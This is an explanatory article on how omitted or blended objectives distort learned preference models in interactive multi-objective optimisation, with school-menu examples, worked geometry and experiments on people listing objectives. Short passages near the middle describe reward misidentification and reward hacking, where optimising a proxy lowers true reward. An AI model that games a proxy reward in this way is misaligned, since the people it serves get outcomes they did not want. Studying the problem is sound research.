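# Omitted and mixed objectives in learned preference models: effects on interactive optimisation

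## How an interactive optimiser learns what a person wants

Interactive optimisation is a family of methods for finding the solution one person would like best when solutions are judged on several objectives. A program proposes candidates, the person (the decision maker) compares a few of them, and a model fitted to those comparisons guides the next round of search. This model is the search's only source of information about the person's preferences. If it omits something the person cares about, or combines things the person considers separately, the search can work as designed and still return the wrong solution.

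School lunches are a convenient example because researchers have optimised real ones. In *Application of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms for Planning Healthy and Balanced School Lunches*, Ramos-Pérez, Miranda and colleagues (2020) planned menus for children aged 4 to 13 from 19 starters, 34 main courses and 14 desserts. Even for five days, there are about 6 × 10¹⁹ possible plans. Nobody can check them all, so a program has to search for a good one, and it needs a rule for telling better menus from worse ones.

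### Objectives, dominance and the Pareto front

An objective, or criterion, is one measurable respect in which solutions are better or worse. Suppose a catering manager is choosing a two-week menu and cares about three: the weekly cost per pupil, a nutrition score out of 100, and variety, counted as the number of different main courses over ten lunches. Take four invented menus:

| Menu | Weekly cost (dollars) | Nutrition score | Different main courses |
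|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.40 | 81 | 4 |
| B | 5.60 | 90 | 4 |
| C | 5.80 | 88 | 9 |
| D | 6.10 | 87 | 7 |

One solution dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. Menu C is cheaper, more nutritious and more varied than menu D, so it dominates D, and the manager has no reason to pick D. None of menus A, B and C dominates another, because A is the cheapest, B the most nutritious and C the most varied. These three form the Pareto front, the set of solutions that cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on another.

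When a problem has many objectives, nearly every solution ends up on the Pareto front, and choosing among them requires information about what the person prefers. *Comparing interactive evolutionary multiobjective optimization methods with an artificial decision maker* (Afsar, Ruiz and Miettinen, 2021) sorts methods by when the person gives that information. In a priori methods, the person states preferences before the search begins, often without knowing what is achievable. In a posteriori methods, the program maps the front first, and the person then picks from what may be a very long list. Interactive methods alternate between searching and asking for preferences, so the person can learn what is feasible and the program need not map parts of the front that don't interest them.

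### True utility

The true utility function gives each solution a number, which is higher for solutions the decision maker would prefer if they considered everything they care about. The manager could not write hers down, and the optimiser has no access to it. For a finite set of menus, such a function exists if she can compare any two of them and her preferences are transitive (if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C). Bouyssou and Pirlot explain this in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, an introduction to the theory of preferences over several criteria.

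The most common form is additive: each objective contributes its own amount and the total is the sum. Suppose the manager's is

$$U = \text{nutrition} - 10 \times \text{cost} + 2 \times \text{variety}.$$

A dollar a week is then worth ten nutrition points to her, and one more main course is worth two. Menu A scores 45, B 42, C 48 and D 40, so she would like C best.

An additive function can represent someone's preferences only if they satisfy preferential independence, which means that trade-offs among some criteria do not depend on the levels of the others. Preferences over meals can easily violate this condition. Bouyssou and Pirlot describe a diner who prefers pizza to steak but likes variety, and so wants steak tomorrow after pizza today, but pizza tomorrow after steak today. No sum of a score for today's meal and a score for tomorrow's can reproduce both choices, because the value of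 tomorrow's pizza depends on today's meal. Adding variety as a separate criterion solves the problem, and many writers on decision analysis hold that failures of independence almost always come from a poor choice of criteria in this way. If they are right, an apparent failure of independence often means that a criterion is missing.

### The loop

Shavarani, López-Ibáñez and Allmendinger (2022), in *Detection of Hidden Objectives and Interactive Objective Reduction*, set out the loop for BCEMOA, an evolutionary algorithm from 2010. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of solutions, produces new ones by combining and randomly altering old ones, and discards the worst. For lunches, that means swapping meals between two plans or replacing one day's lunch with another. With the settings used in their experiments, the loop runs like this:

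1. The program starts from 100 random solutions and evolves them for 200 generations. It has no preferences to go on yet, so it ranks solutions by dominance and breaks ties in favour of those in thinly populated regions.
2. It picks five solutions and shows the decision maker their objective values.
3. The decision maker ranks the five.
4. The program fits a utility function to all the rankings collected so far, using a support vector machine, a standard technique for learning from examples. The result is the learned preference model.
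5. The search goes on for another 30 generations. Dominance still comes first, but the learned function now breaks the ties.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat, up to six times in all. After 500 generations the program returns one solution.

The search produces 100 new solutions per generation, or about 50,000 in total, and the decision maker sees at most 30 of them. The learned function has to evaluate the rest in the person's place.

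Rankings and pairwise comparisons are popular because people find them easy. Quadt, Čule and colleagues (2026), in *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning*, point out that stating a preference for one solution over another is much easier than giving both a number, especially if the numbers must stay consistent over a large set. However, each answer carries little information. Suppose the manager prefers A to B. The two are equally varied, but A is 1.20 dollars cheaper and B scores 9 points higher on nutrition. Under an additive model with constant weights, her answer shows only that a dollar is worth more than 9 ÷ 1.20 = 7.5 nutrition points to her. Further answers are needed to narrow the range.

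In the algorithms that Quadt and colleagues review, the fitted function has grown more complex, from a weighted sum in 2003, through polynomials and Gaussian processes, to a neural network in 2023. Most of these functions still take the objective values as their inputs. A more flexible function can represent more complicated preferences among the objectives it includes, but it cannot make up for a missing input.

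The program optimises the learned function as a proxy for the person's true utility. The value-learning question is when optimising this proxy gives the person what they want. López-Ibáñez and Knowles (2015), in *Machine Decision Makers as a Laboratory for Interactive EMO*, say that a key challenge of the whole field is that a human's "hidden or unknown preferences" ultimately determine how good a solution is.

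Utility loss is the true utility of the best available solution minus the true utility of the one the method returns. If the program gives the manager menu A, the loss is 48 − 45 = 3. This number means little without a scale, because comparisons reveal only an order and many different functions give the same order. Experimenters therefore often rescale utility so that the worst solution found scores 0 and the best scores 1. They also need to know the true utility, which nobody knows for a real person. Much of the evidence therefore comes from machine decision makers, which are programs that answer the optimiser's questions using a known utility function with human-like errors added.

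### Where an objective can go missing

Leaving out an objective can do harm even when other safeguards remain. In *Improving school lunch menus with multi-objective optimisation*, Stern, Levine and colleagues (2023) redesigned weekly menus for Boston's public schools, requiring every menu to meet the federal nutrition standards. Minimising cost alone saved 2.60 dollars of the 6.79-dollar weekly cost per pupil, but the menu scored 81 on a 100-point healthy-eating index, against 84 for the existing menus. The researchers also estimated that children would eat less of the food. Giving equal weight to cost, nutrition, consumption and environmental impact reduced the saving to 0.87 dollars but raised the nutrition score above that of the existing menus.

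Stern and colleagues chose the objectives themselves and did not ask anyone to compare menus. In an interactive system, an objective can be missing from the person's answers, the model or the search, and the consequences differ. Suppose the missing objective is variety.

The manager may not think of variety while answering, a lapse that psychologists have documented. Looking at rows of figures, she weighs cost against nutrition and ranks the menus A, B, C, D. A model that values a dollar at ten nutrition points and gives variety no weight reproduces her ranking exactly. The program returns A, at a utility loss of 3, and she discovers the problem when the same four main courses keep coming round. More questions would not have helped, because she would have kept answering the same way, and neither would a consistency test, because her answers are consistent. López-Ibáñez and Knowles build this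 lapse into their machine decision maker by holding the omitted objectives constant whenever it ranks solutions.

Now suppose she does consider variety, but the model has no variable for it. She ranks the menus C, A, B, D. On cost and nutrition alone, B dominates C, so ranking C above B looks like a mistake. No function that rewards low cost and high nutrition can reproduce this ranking. According to Shavarani and colleagues, this pattern, in which a person prefers a dominated solution and so appears "non-rational", typically results from a mismatch between the objectives the program optimises and those the person uses.

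Such a contradiction is an ambiguous warning, because a tired or careless person could also produce one. So could someone whose preferences have changed since the last round. *Dynamic Detection of Relevant Objectives and Adaptation to Preference Drifts* (Shavarani, Golabi and colleagues, 2024) treats such changes as a common effect of learning about the problem. A program that treats every contradiction as noise will average it out and fail to detect the warning.

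The warning may also never appear, depending on which menus the program shows. Suppose the manager sees only A and C, and picks C for its variety. C costs 1.40 dollars more and scores 7 points higher on nutrition. With no variable for variety, a weighted sum can fit her choice only by valuing a dollar at less than five nutrition points, when the true figure is ten. Every weight in that range fits her choice perfectly but ranks B first. B is the worst of the three menus on the front, with a utility loss of 6.

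The search can lose an objective even when the answers and the model both include it. In the loop above, dominance takes priority and the learned function only breaks ties. If the program checks dominance on cost and nutrition alone, B pushes C down the ranking before the learned function is used. That leaves A and B, and even a flawless model can only choose the better of the two, which is A. The search discards varied menus early, so the manager never sees them. A hidden objective is one that influences the person's answers but that the search does not optimise. An irrelevant objective is one that the search optimises although the person does not care about it, which mainly wastes effort. Hidden objectives are often missing from the model as well. For example, in the version of BCEMOA that Shavarani and colleagues use for comparison in their 2022 experiments, the dominance check and the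 learned function share one fixed list of objectives.

Each of these problems needs its own repair, because fixing one does not fix the others. Adding a variable for variety to the model does not help if the manager is not thinking about variety when she answers. If the model has no such variable, reminding her about variety makes her previously consistent answers hard to fit with the model.

### Mixed objectives

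A model can also contain a mixed objective, which is a criterion that combines two or more criteria the person would judge separately. Older papers use the term "confounded" for such criteria. For example, Stewart (1996) simulated both the omission and the confounding of criteria as faults in additive models.

The lunch planner of Ramos-Pérez and colleagues, for example, has two objectives, cost and repetition, and treats nutrition only as a set of limits that every plan must respect. The repetition score adds up separate penalties for serving the same course again and for repeating each of ten food groups. Repeating meat carries a penalty of 3 and repeating vegetables 0.1, so one extra helping of meat counts as much as thirty of vegetables. That ratio is reasonable for someone who wants less meat on the menu, but a manager who dislikes both kinds of repetition equally has no way to convey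 it. Her answers can change the weight on the total score but not the thirty-to-one ratio within it. Two menus with the same score may look very different to her, and the model cannot explain why she prefers one of them.

For their simulations, López-Ibáñez and Knowles define the blend as

$$\hat z = (1-\gamma)\,z_1 + \gamma\,z_2,$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are two of the person's own criteria, $\hat z$ is the one the optimiser works with, and $\gamma$ sets the degree of mixing. At $\gamma = 0$ the criterion is pure. At $\gamma = 0.2$ a fifth of it belongs to something else.

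Omitting a criterion removes the information about it, whereas mixing keeps that information but combines the criterion with another at a fixed rate of exchange. Mixing does no damage if the person's own rate happens to match, or if the two criteria improve together across all the available solutions. In the second case, Shavarani and colleagues note from earlier work on reducing the number of objectives, a program can merge the criteria without making the results worse. Mixing becomes a problem when the search reaches solutions that do well on one criterion and badly on the other, such as a menu that hardly ever repeats meat but serves carrots every day.

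## A two-objective problem worked by hand

A problem with two objectives and a circular Pareto front is small enough to solve with pencil and paper, so it is easy to see where each loss comes from. Call the objectives $f_1$ and $f_2$, and suppose that more of each is better. They could be the nutrition and variety of a school menu, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, although the example is only an illustration and no real menus lie behind it. The decision maker's true utility function is

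$$U = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2, \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1,$$

and the available solutions fill a quarter of a disc:

$$f_1^2 + f_2^2 \le 1, \qquad f_1, f_2 \ge 0.$$

From any point inside the disc, we can improve both objectives at once. On the arc, improving one worsens the other, so the arc is the Pareto front.

Solutions of equal utility lie on a straight line, and the best solution is the point where the highest such line touches the arc. That point lies in the direction of the weights, at $(w_1, w_2)/\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2}$, and its utility is $\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2}$. With equal weights, the best solution is (0.707, 0.707), with a utility of 0.707.

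### Dropping an objective or merging two

Suppose the program leaves out $f_2$ and optimises $f_1$ alone. It returns (1, 0), which has a utility of $w_1$. With equal weights, this utility is 0.5, while the best possible is 0.707, so the loss is 29%. The disc limits the loss, which could be unlimited in a problem without such a constraint.

Suppose the program merges the objectives and maximises $f_1 + f_2$. It returns (0.707, 0.707) whatever the person's weights are. Because the weights sum to one, this solution is always worth 0.707. For someone with equal weights, merging loses nothing. For someone with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the best solution is (0.970, 0.243), worth 0.825, so merging loses 14%. Dropping $f_2$ would return (1, 0), worth 0.8, a loss of only 3%.

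Since dropping $f_2$ always yields $w_1$ and merging always yields 0.707, dropping is better once $w_1$ exceeds 0.707.

| $w_1$ | Best utility | Loss from dropping $f_2$ | Loss from merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.707 | 29.3% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.721 | 16.8% | 1.9% |
| 0.7 | 0.762 | 8.1% | 7.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.825 | 3.0% | 14.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.906 | 0.6% | 21.9% |

Merging gives $f_2$ as much influence as $f_1$. For a person who cares mostly about $f_1$, that is a bigger error than giving $f_2$ none, even though merging keeps some information about $f_2$. On a circular front, the program achieves a share of the best utility equal to the cosine of the angle between the weights it uses and the true ones. True weights of 0.8 and 0.2 are 14 degrees from the $f_1$ axis (omitting $f_2$) and 31 degrees from equal weights (merging).

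McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, worked through the same quarter circle for a person with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Equal weights achieved 90% of the best utility, and swapping the two weights achieved 60%. He then changed the shape of the front to $f_1^a + f_2^a = 1$, where a larger $a$ makes it bulge further outwards. The balanced solution on this front scores $2^{-1/a}$ on each objective, so dropping the lesser objective is better than weighting both equally once $w_1$ exceeds that number. At $a = 1.1$, where the front is almost straight, the threshold is only 0.53. At $a = 8$ it is 0.92, because the balanced solution scores 0.92 on both objectives, which would satisfy nearly everyone. Whether merging the objectives is safe therefore depends on the shape of the front as well as the person's weights.

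### What a fit on one objective estimates

So far we have given the program its objective. An interactive optimiser has to learn the objective, and leaving out $f_2$ also distorts what it learns about $f_1$.

Suppose first that the person gives each candidate a score equal to its true utility, and the program fits a straight line to the scores using $f_1$ alone. In any sample of candidates, $f_2$ splits into a part that varies in line with $f_1$ and a remainder $e$ that is uncorrelated with it:

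$$f_2 = a + b f_1 + e.$$

Here $a$ is a constant (unrelated to the exponent above) and $b$ is the slope of $f_2$ on $f_1$ in the sample. Substituting this into the utility function, as Cunningham does for the general case in lecture slides on regression, gives

$$U = w_2 a + (w_1 + w_2 b) f_1 + w_2 e.$$

The fitted slope is therefore $w_1 + w_2 b$ instead of $w_1$. The extra term, $w_2 b$, is omitted-variable bias, which is zero only if the person does not care about $f_2$ or the two objectives are uncorrelated in the sample. If both weights are 0.5 and $b = 0.5$, the program would estimate a weight of 0.75 for $f_1$, because candidates with more $f_1$ also tend to have more $f_2$ and the program attributes part of the effect of $f_2$ to $f_1$. If $b$ is negative, the program underestimates the weight of $f_1$. More answers about the same kinds of candidates make the estimate more precise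 but do not remove the bias.

The same thing happens when the person compares candidates instead of scoring them. The difference in utility between two candidates is $w_1$ times their difference in $f_1$ plus $w_2$ times their difference in $f_2$, and the difference in $f_2$ tends to be $b$ times the difference in $f_1$. Comparisons determine the sign of the fitted weight but not its scale, and the sign sets the direction of the search.

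*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which a simulated robot arm was trained to feed a patient with a spoon. A program with a known reward function compared examples of the robot's behaviour, a neural network learned a reward from these comparisons, and the robot trained on the learned reward. The robot succeeded 97% of the time when the network had all the relevant information, but only 4% of the time when information about the food was hidden from the network. Without that information, the network gave too much weight to the distance between spoon and mouth, and some weight to joint angles and movements that had no bearing on the true reward. As a result, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

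A robot that was equally unable to see the food succeeded 99% of the time when it trained on the true reward, so that limitation was not the cause. A neural network with many inputs does not follow the two-variable formula exactly, but it makes the same kind of error, using visible features in place of a hidden one.

### How the search changes the sample

The slope $b$ describes a sample of candidates. As the search replaces these candidates with better ones, $b$ changes, and the apparent value of $f_1$ changes with it.

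With equal weights again, the true weight of $f_1$ is 0.5 throughout. If the first candidates are spread evenly over the disc, $b$ is −0.30 and the fitted slope is 0.35, which is too low but has the right sign. An ordinary search then discards dominated solutions, and the remaining ones cluster near the arc. For candidates scattered along the whole arc, McClelland calculated a correlation of −0.93 between the objectives. The objectives have equal variance in his calculation, so $b$ is also −0.93 and the fitted slope falls to 0.03. Once the search has narrowed to a small stretch of the arc, $b$ is the slope of the arc there, $-f_1/f_2$.

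| Where the candidates lie | $b$ | Fitted slope for $f_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over the disc | −0.30 | 0.35 |
| Along the whole arc | −0.93 | 0.03 |
| On the arc near $f_1 = 0.6$ | −0.75 | 0.125 |
| On the arc near $f_1 = 0.8$ | −1.33 | −0.167 |

The sign changes at $f_1 = 0.707$, where the best solution lies. The person prefers (0.6, 0.8) to (0.5, 0.87), choosing more $f_1$, but prefers (0.8, 0.6) to (0.9, 0.44), choosing less. If only $f_1$ is recorded, the person seems to have changed their mind about whether $f_1$ is good, and a program that checks for drifting preferences could easily report a drift. If a program fits a straight line to answers collected near $f_1 = 0.8$ and extrapolates it to all values of $f_1$, it will recommend $f_1 = 0$, where the utility is at most 0.5.

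Decision analysts found the same effect in the 1970s, while debating whether weights matter. Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that crude weights, including equal ones, are good enough for many predictions. Newman (1976), in *Differential Weighting in Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement*, found that this holds if the criteria are uncorrelated or positively correlated. When he compared equal weights with weights based on the rank of each criterion, the squared correlation between the two totals was at least about 0.79 for up to ten uncorrelated criteria. With negative correlations, different weights could lead to different choices.

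Negative correlations between attributes are normal when the aim is to choose an option. *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making* (Stillwell and Edwards, 1979) illustrates this with eight imaginary cars, each with random scores on four attributes. The correlation between the second and third attributes was +0.06 across all eight cars, and −0.89 after the four dominated cars were removed. For a buyer with weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, using equal weights then led to the wrong choice, with a loss of 17.3%.

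A correlation from four cars means little on its own, but Stillwell and Edwards also report a 1973 simulation by David Seaver with 1,000 options and five criteria. Among the 100 options that no other option dominated, nine of the ten correlations between pairs of criteria were negative. The correlation between utilities under the true weights and under equal weights was 0.75 for all 1,000 options but 0.51 for the 100 undominated ones.

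However, how well a model predicts the person's ratings is a poor guide to how much utility is lost by using it. For weights of 0.75 and 0.25 on the quarter circle, McClelland found that equal weights explain only 12.4% of the variance in the person's ratings along the front, yet the solution they select has 90% of the best utility. Dropping the lesser objective gives a higher correlation with the ratings than equal weights once the larger weight exceeds 0.58, but it returns a better solution only once that weight exceeds 0.71.

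A search that has been raising utility can suddenly start to lower it. Suppose a search for more $f_1$ starts from (0.5, 0.6), where the utility with equal weights is 0.55. Inside the disc, it can increase $f_1$ without changing $f_2$, so utility rises steadily to 0.70 at (0.8, 0.6), where the search reaches the arc. From then on, the loss in $f_2$ outweighs each gain in $f_1$, and utility falls to 0.5 at (1, 0), below its starting value. The objective visible to the program, $f_1$, rises throughout.

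*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the same geometry in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. Training moves in the direction of the proxy reward until it reaches the border of what is possible. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is large enough, following the border then lowers the true reward. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the term "extremal Goodhart" for cases where optimisation leaves the range in which a proxy and a goal were correlated. These cases are hard to predict from earlier behaviour because behaviour changes sharply at that point.

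*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds this change into a definition of reward hacking. A proxy reward must correlate with the true reward under a base policy, which is some ordinary way of behaving before optimisation. Average vehicle speed, for example, is a reasonable proxy for good traffic flow when people drive normally. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives less true reward than the base policy did. The search that went from 0.55 to 0.5 meets this second condition if we treat its starting point as the base policy.

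Their remedy is to penalise departures from the base policy, which, as *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) explains, keeps the learned policy close to the base when the correlation is weak. In the quarter circle, a penalty that happened to stop the search at (0.8, 0.6) would have achieved 99% of the best utility. But starting from (0.5, 0.1), the same movement reaches the arc at (0.995, 0.1), where utility is only 0.55. Staying close to the starting point limits the harm from a missing objective but does not direct the search to the best solution.

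### Why a more flexible model is not enough

A straight line in $f_1$ cannot represent a preference that rises and then falls, but a curve can. On the arc, $f_2$ is determined by $f_1$, so with equal weights

$$U = 0.5 f_1 + 0.5\sqrt{1 - f_1^2}.$$

This curve peaks at $f_1 = 0.707$. A flexible model with $f_1$ as its only input could learn the curve from candidates on the arc, and it would fit all the answers that looked contradictory. If the candidates stayed on the arc, the program could find the best solution without measuring $f_2$.

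McClelland mentions a Massachusetts school board that had to divide a fixed budget among four subject areas. If there had been only two areas and the board had to spend all the money, the amount for one would have determined the amount for the other, so a model of one variable would have been enough. With four areas, it takes three numbers to describe a budget.

In the quarter disc, only the search can keep candidates on the arc, and a search that ignores $f_2$ has no mechanism for doing so. The learned curve is highest at $f_1 = 0.707$. Every solution on the line from (0.707, 0) to (0.707, 0.707) therefore gets the same score from the model, but their utilities range from 0.354 to 0.707. If the program picks one of them at random, the expected utility is 0.53, a loss of 25%. The program cannot aim for the top of the line because that would require increasing $f_2$, which its model does not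 include.

The version of BCEMOA that Shavarani and colleagues use for comparison ranks solutions by dominance before it applies the curve. With $f_1$ as the only objective on the program's list, a solution with more $f_1$ dominates any solution with less, so the search heads for (1, 0) however accurate the curve is.

### Mixing that a model can undo and mixing that it cannot

Mixing is sometimes harmless. Suppose the program works with two blends instead of the original objectives:

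$$g_1 = 0.8 f_1 + 0.2 f_2, \qquad g_2 = 0.2 f_1 + 0.8 f_2.$$

The first is the blend that simulations use, with $\gamma = 0.2$. Both criteria are mixed, but the two numbers still contain everything needed to recover the originals:

$$f_1 = \frac{4g_1 - g_2}{3}, \qquad f_2 = \frac{4g_2 - g_1}{3}.$$

A blend that can be reversed like this is invertible. Substituting these expressions into the utility function gives

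$$U = \frac{(4w_1 - w_2)\,g_1 + (4w_2 - w_1)\,g_2}{3},$$

which is still a weighted sum. A linear model fitted to $g_1$ and $g_2$ can therefore reproduce the person's preferences exactly, and mixing costs it nothing.

This assumes that the program allows negative weights. For a person with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the formula gives $g_1$ a weight of 1.17 and $g_2$ a weight of −0.17. Many programs assume that more of every criterion is better, and discard solutions that are dominated on the criteria they use. Such a program would discard this person's best solution, and the nearest one it would keep is (0.970, 0.243). The loss is under 1% here, but it comes from the program's assumption, since the blends have lost no information.

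Curved preferences cause more trouble. Add a third objective, $f_3$, which the program measures correctly, and suppose that the person's utility is

$$U = 2f_1 - f_1^2 + f_2 + f_3.$$

Each further increase in $f_1$ is now worth less than the one before, but the function is still additive. *Incremental Recursive Ranking Grouping for Large Scale Global Optimization* (2022) gives a test for additivity, which requires the mixed second derivative to be zero. This derivative measures whether the effect of one variable depends on another. It is zero for $f_1$ and $f_2$, but 8/9 after the change to $g_1$ and $g_2$.

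A small increase in $g_1$ with $g_2$ held fixed is worth $(7 - 8f_1)/3$ times as much as the same increase in $f_3$. At $g_1 = 0.4$, this ratio is 1.27 when $g_2 = 0.4$ and 1.53 when $g_2 = 0.7$. Because the trade-off between $g_1$ and $f_3$ depends on $g_2$, the blended criteria violate preferential independence, which Abbas and Sun (2015) call one of the most widely used conditions for constructing a utility function. No additive model of $g_1$, $g_2$ and $f_3$ can represent this person's preferences, whatever curves it uses, although an additive model of the original objectives could.

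People who test optimisation algorithms do this to their problems on purpose. *Experimental Comparisons of Derivative Free Optimization Algorithms* (2010) describes rotating a function's variables so that an algorithm can no longer optimise them one at a time. *Exploiting Structure with Anisotropic Consensus-Based Optimization* (2026) rotates a test function across more and more dimensions, gradually weakening its additive structure. Rotation is invertible, so it leaves the best solution available and only makes the problem harder for methods that rely on additivity.

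A model can also learn to undo an invertible blend. Projection pursuit regression, described in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023), adds up curved functions of linear combinations of its inputs and learns both the functions and the combinations from the data. Given $g_1$ and $g_2$, it could find the combinations that correspond to $f_1$ and $f_2$. With enough of these functions it can approximate any continuous function, but it then has much more to learn from a person who may rank only 30 solutions.

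Merging is different because it leaves one number where there were two. Write the sum as $s = f_1 + f_2$ and the difference as $d = f_1 - f_2$. The utility function becomes

$$U = \tfrac{1}{2}s + \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 - w_2)\,d.$$

With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, this is $0.5s + 0.3d$. A program given only $s$ omits $d$, so merging two objectives is the same as leaving out their difference. The omitted-variable formula applies again, and the fitted slope for $s$ is 0.5 plus 0.3 times the slope of $d$ on $s$ in the sample.

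The solutions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) both have $s = 1$. This person values the first at 0.74 and the second at 0.26, but any function of $s$ must give them the same score. Collecting more comparisons does not help while $s$ is the model's only input. One further measurement would be enough, provided it is not also a function of $s$. For example, if $f_1$ is also measured, subtracting it from $s$ gives $f_2$.

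## People asked to list their own objectives

People are poor at listing all their objectives, even when the decision matters to them, so a program that asks for a full list before the search begins may still leave some out. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) reports three experiments with business students. In each one, the students' own lists covered less than half of the objectives they later called relevant.

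### Listing first, then ticking

In the first experiment, 62 MBA students were asked to imagine that they had not yet chosen a business school and to list every objective relevant to the choice. They then saw a master list of 28 objectives, such as "availability of electives", and ticked those that mattered to them. Next to each ticked item, they noted which of their own entries it matched, if any. A ticked item without a match counted as an omission. Finally, they ranked their ten most important objectives.

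In the second experiment, 70 students on an executive MBA course considered the same decision. The researchers asked for the rankings about a week later, when students would find it harder to remember which objectives they had thought of themselves. In the third experiment, 28 students who were then choosing a summer internship had a week to think about their objectives, with a reminder halfway through.

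| Decision | Ticked as relevant | On the student's own list | Omitted | Share omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business school | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 56% |
| Business school (executive course) | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 | 54% |
| Summer internship | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 | 53% |

Many of the omitted objectives were important. In the first experiment, 10% of students did not list the objective they ranked highest, and 71% left out at least one of their top five. In the second, the figures were 35% and 79%. On a scale of 1 to 9, the internship students gave an average importance of 7.4 to the objectives they had listed and 6.8 to those they had omitted.

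Lack of effort does not seem to explain the omissions. If it did, the students with the shortest lists should have found the most new objectives on the master list, but Bond and colleagues found no such relationship. Students were generous when matching their own entries to the master list, which makes their lists look more complete than they were. One student matched an entry about multicultural coworkers to an item about meeting senior managers.

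However, eight omitted items may amount to fewer than eight missing criteria. The internship list had separate items for enhancing a résumé, becoming more attractive to employers and working at a respected company. The researchers deliberately did not separate ends from means, so a student who listed "a good job afterwards" could still have omitted several ways of getting one. Leaving those out would make little difference to a model that already includes getting a good job.

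The same paper reports that Keeney interviewed 12 executives of Seagate Software about the company's objectives, prompting them with topics such as customers and shareholders and letting them correct his notes. The combined list had 39 specific objectives, and the average executive had named 14 of them. The executives agreed that the full list represented the company's objectives. Because this was a group judgment about a company's objectives, it is weaker evidence that each executive had forgotten 25 of their own.

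These experiments show what an interactive optimiser's model would lack if an analyst built it from the person's list. Bond and colleagues warn that such models will often suffer from omitted-variable bias, the distortion worked out above for a fit on one objective. The experiments do not show what would be missing from the person's comparisons. A student who forgot to list location may still reject a school after seeing where it is, which would make location a hidden objective. If nothing on the screen brings location to mind, it will be missing from the answers too. The researchers did not test whether the omissions led to worse decisions, so anyone who simulates a machine decision maker that ignores a criterion is assuming that people also overlook the objectives they forgot to list when they compare options.

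### Prompts that help people list more

Asking people to check their lists achieves very little. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) asked 295 MBA students to list their objectives for an internship. The students listed 6.4 on average, and each then received one of six prompts.

| Prompt | Objectives added |
|---|---|
| Review your list and add any you have missed | 0.55 |
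| Research shows that people miss over half; add any more | 2.77 |
| The same message; add at least three | 3.08 |
| The same message; add at least six | 3.90 |
| The same message; add at least nine | 4.87 |
| The same message, with four categories to consider | 3.56 |

People apparently search for missing objectives only if they believe some are missing. The researchers recommend challenging them to double the length of their list. Students rated the added objectives as highly as the original ones, but this is weak evidence that the added objectives are important, because most of the prompts had told students that the objectives people miss matter just as much.

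Examples were less useful. In another experiment, with 158 students, some saw four sample objectives before writing their own. They later recognised, on average, 10.8 further objectives on the master list, compared with 7.9 for students who started with a blank page. This may be because seeing part of a list can make the rest harder to recall, as memory research has found. Students whose page was divided into categories wrote more entries but still omitted 7.9 objectives.

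Bond and colleagues suggest that people think too narrowly as well as too little, listing several objectives of one kind and forgetting the other kinds. To test this, they returned to the 2008 data, sorted the master list into four categories and ranked the categories for each student by how many objectives the student had listed in each. In the first experiment, students listed an average of 2.60 objectives in their top category and 0.58 in their bottom one. An even spread would have given 1.84 and 1.36.

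Ranking categories by how many objectives a person listed in each creates a gap between the fullest and emptiest categories, even if people list objectives at random. Suppose someone has 16 relevant objectives in four equal categories and lists seven at random. On average, the fullest category will hold 2.8 of them and the emptiest 0.7, compared with an even share of 1.75. The gap in the data is no larger than this, so people's own accounts are better evidence of narrow thinking. In a survey about choosing a poster, 49% of those who explained their omissions described their thinking as too narrow, and 36% said they had not thought enough.

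### Remembered or suggested

When someone recognises an objective on a master list, they may have held it all along, or the list may have suggested it to them. The internship students were probably not ticking objectives carelessly. The researchers added "allows me to mentor other employees", which had not been on any list, to the objectives the students rated, and it scored only 2.9 out of 9. The lists may still have suggested some objectives, because people can sincerely agree with a suggestion once they see it.

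Prompts that name no objective give better evidence. In the 2010 paper, 20 doctoral students listed their objectives for choosing a dissertation topic. They then saw headings such as "personal objectives after graduating" and could add more objectives before seeing the master list. On average, they ticked 21.9 objectives on the master list. Of these, 9.6 matched their first list, 2.9 matched only what they had added under the headings, and 9.4 matched neither. So the students could produce about a quarter of the objectives missing from their first lists without anyone naming them. They could have forgotten the other three quarters, or the master list could have suggested them.

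Whether an objective improves the final solution depends on whether the person goes on caring about it. If the catering manager values variety only while a list reminds her of it, a menu chosen for its variety will later seem needlessly expensive. If she goes on valuing variety, it doesn't matter where the idea came from. The internship students gave their high ratings about five days after ticking the items, which suggests that they still cared about the objectives to some extent, but the researchers' email had named the objectives again. A stricter test would be to ask people to write a new list weeks later without any reminder.

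### Lists written by language models

Few decisions come with a master list of objectives, but a language model can write one for almost any decision. Simon and Siebert tested such lists for organisational and policy decisions. Most of the objectives were reasonable individually, but the sets left out important objectives and included inessential and redundant ones. They often contained objectives that were only means to an end, even when the prompt had ruled these out. In INFORMS's *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality*, Keeney called two of the lists "better than most individuals could create" but unsuitable for evaluating options as they stood. Asking the model to reason step by step and then to revise its list after criticism produced smaller, better-structured sets.

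These findings concern the quality of the lists, not how many forgotten objectives a person would recover by reading one. If examples do hinder recall, people should write their own list before seeing the model's. Bond and colleagues recommend the same order for any ready-made list.

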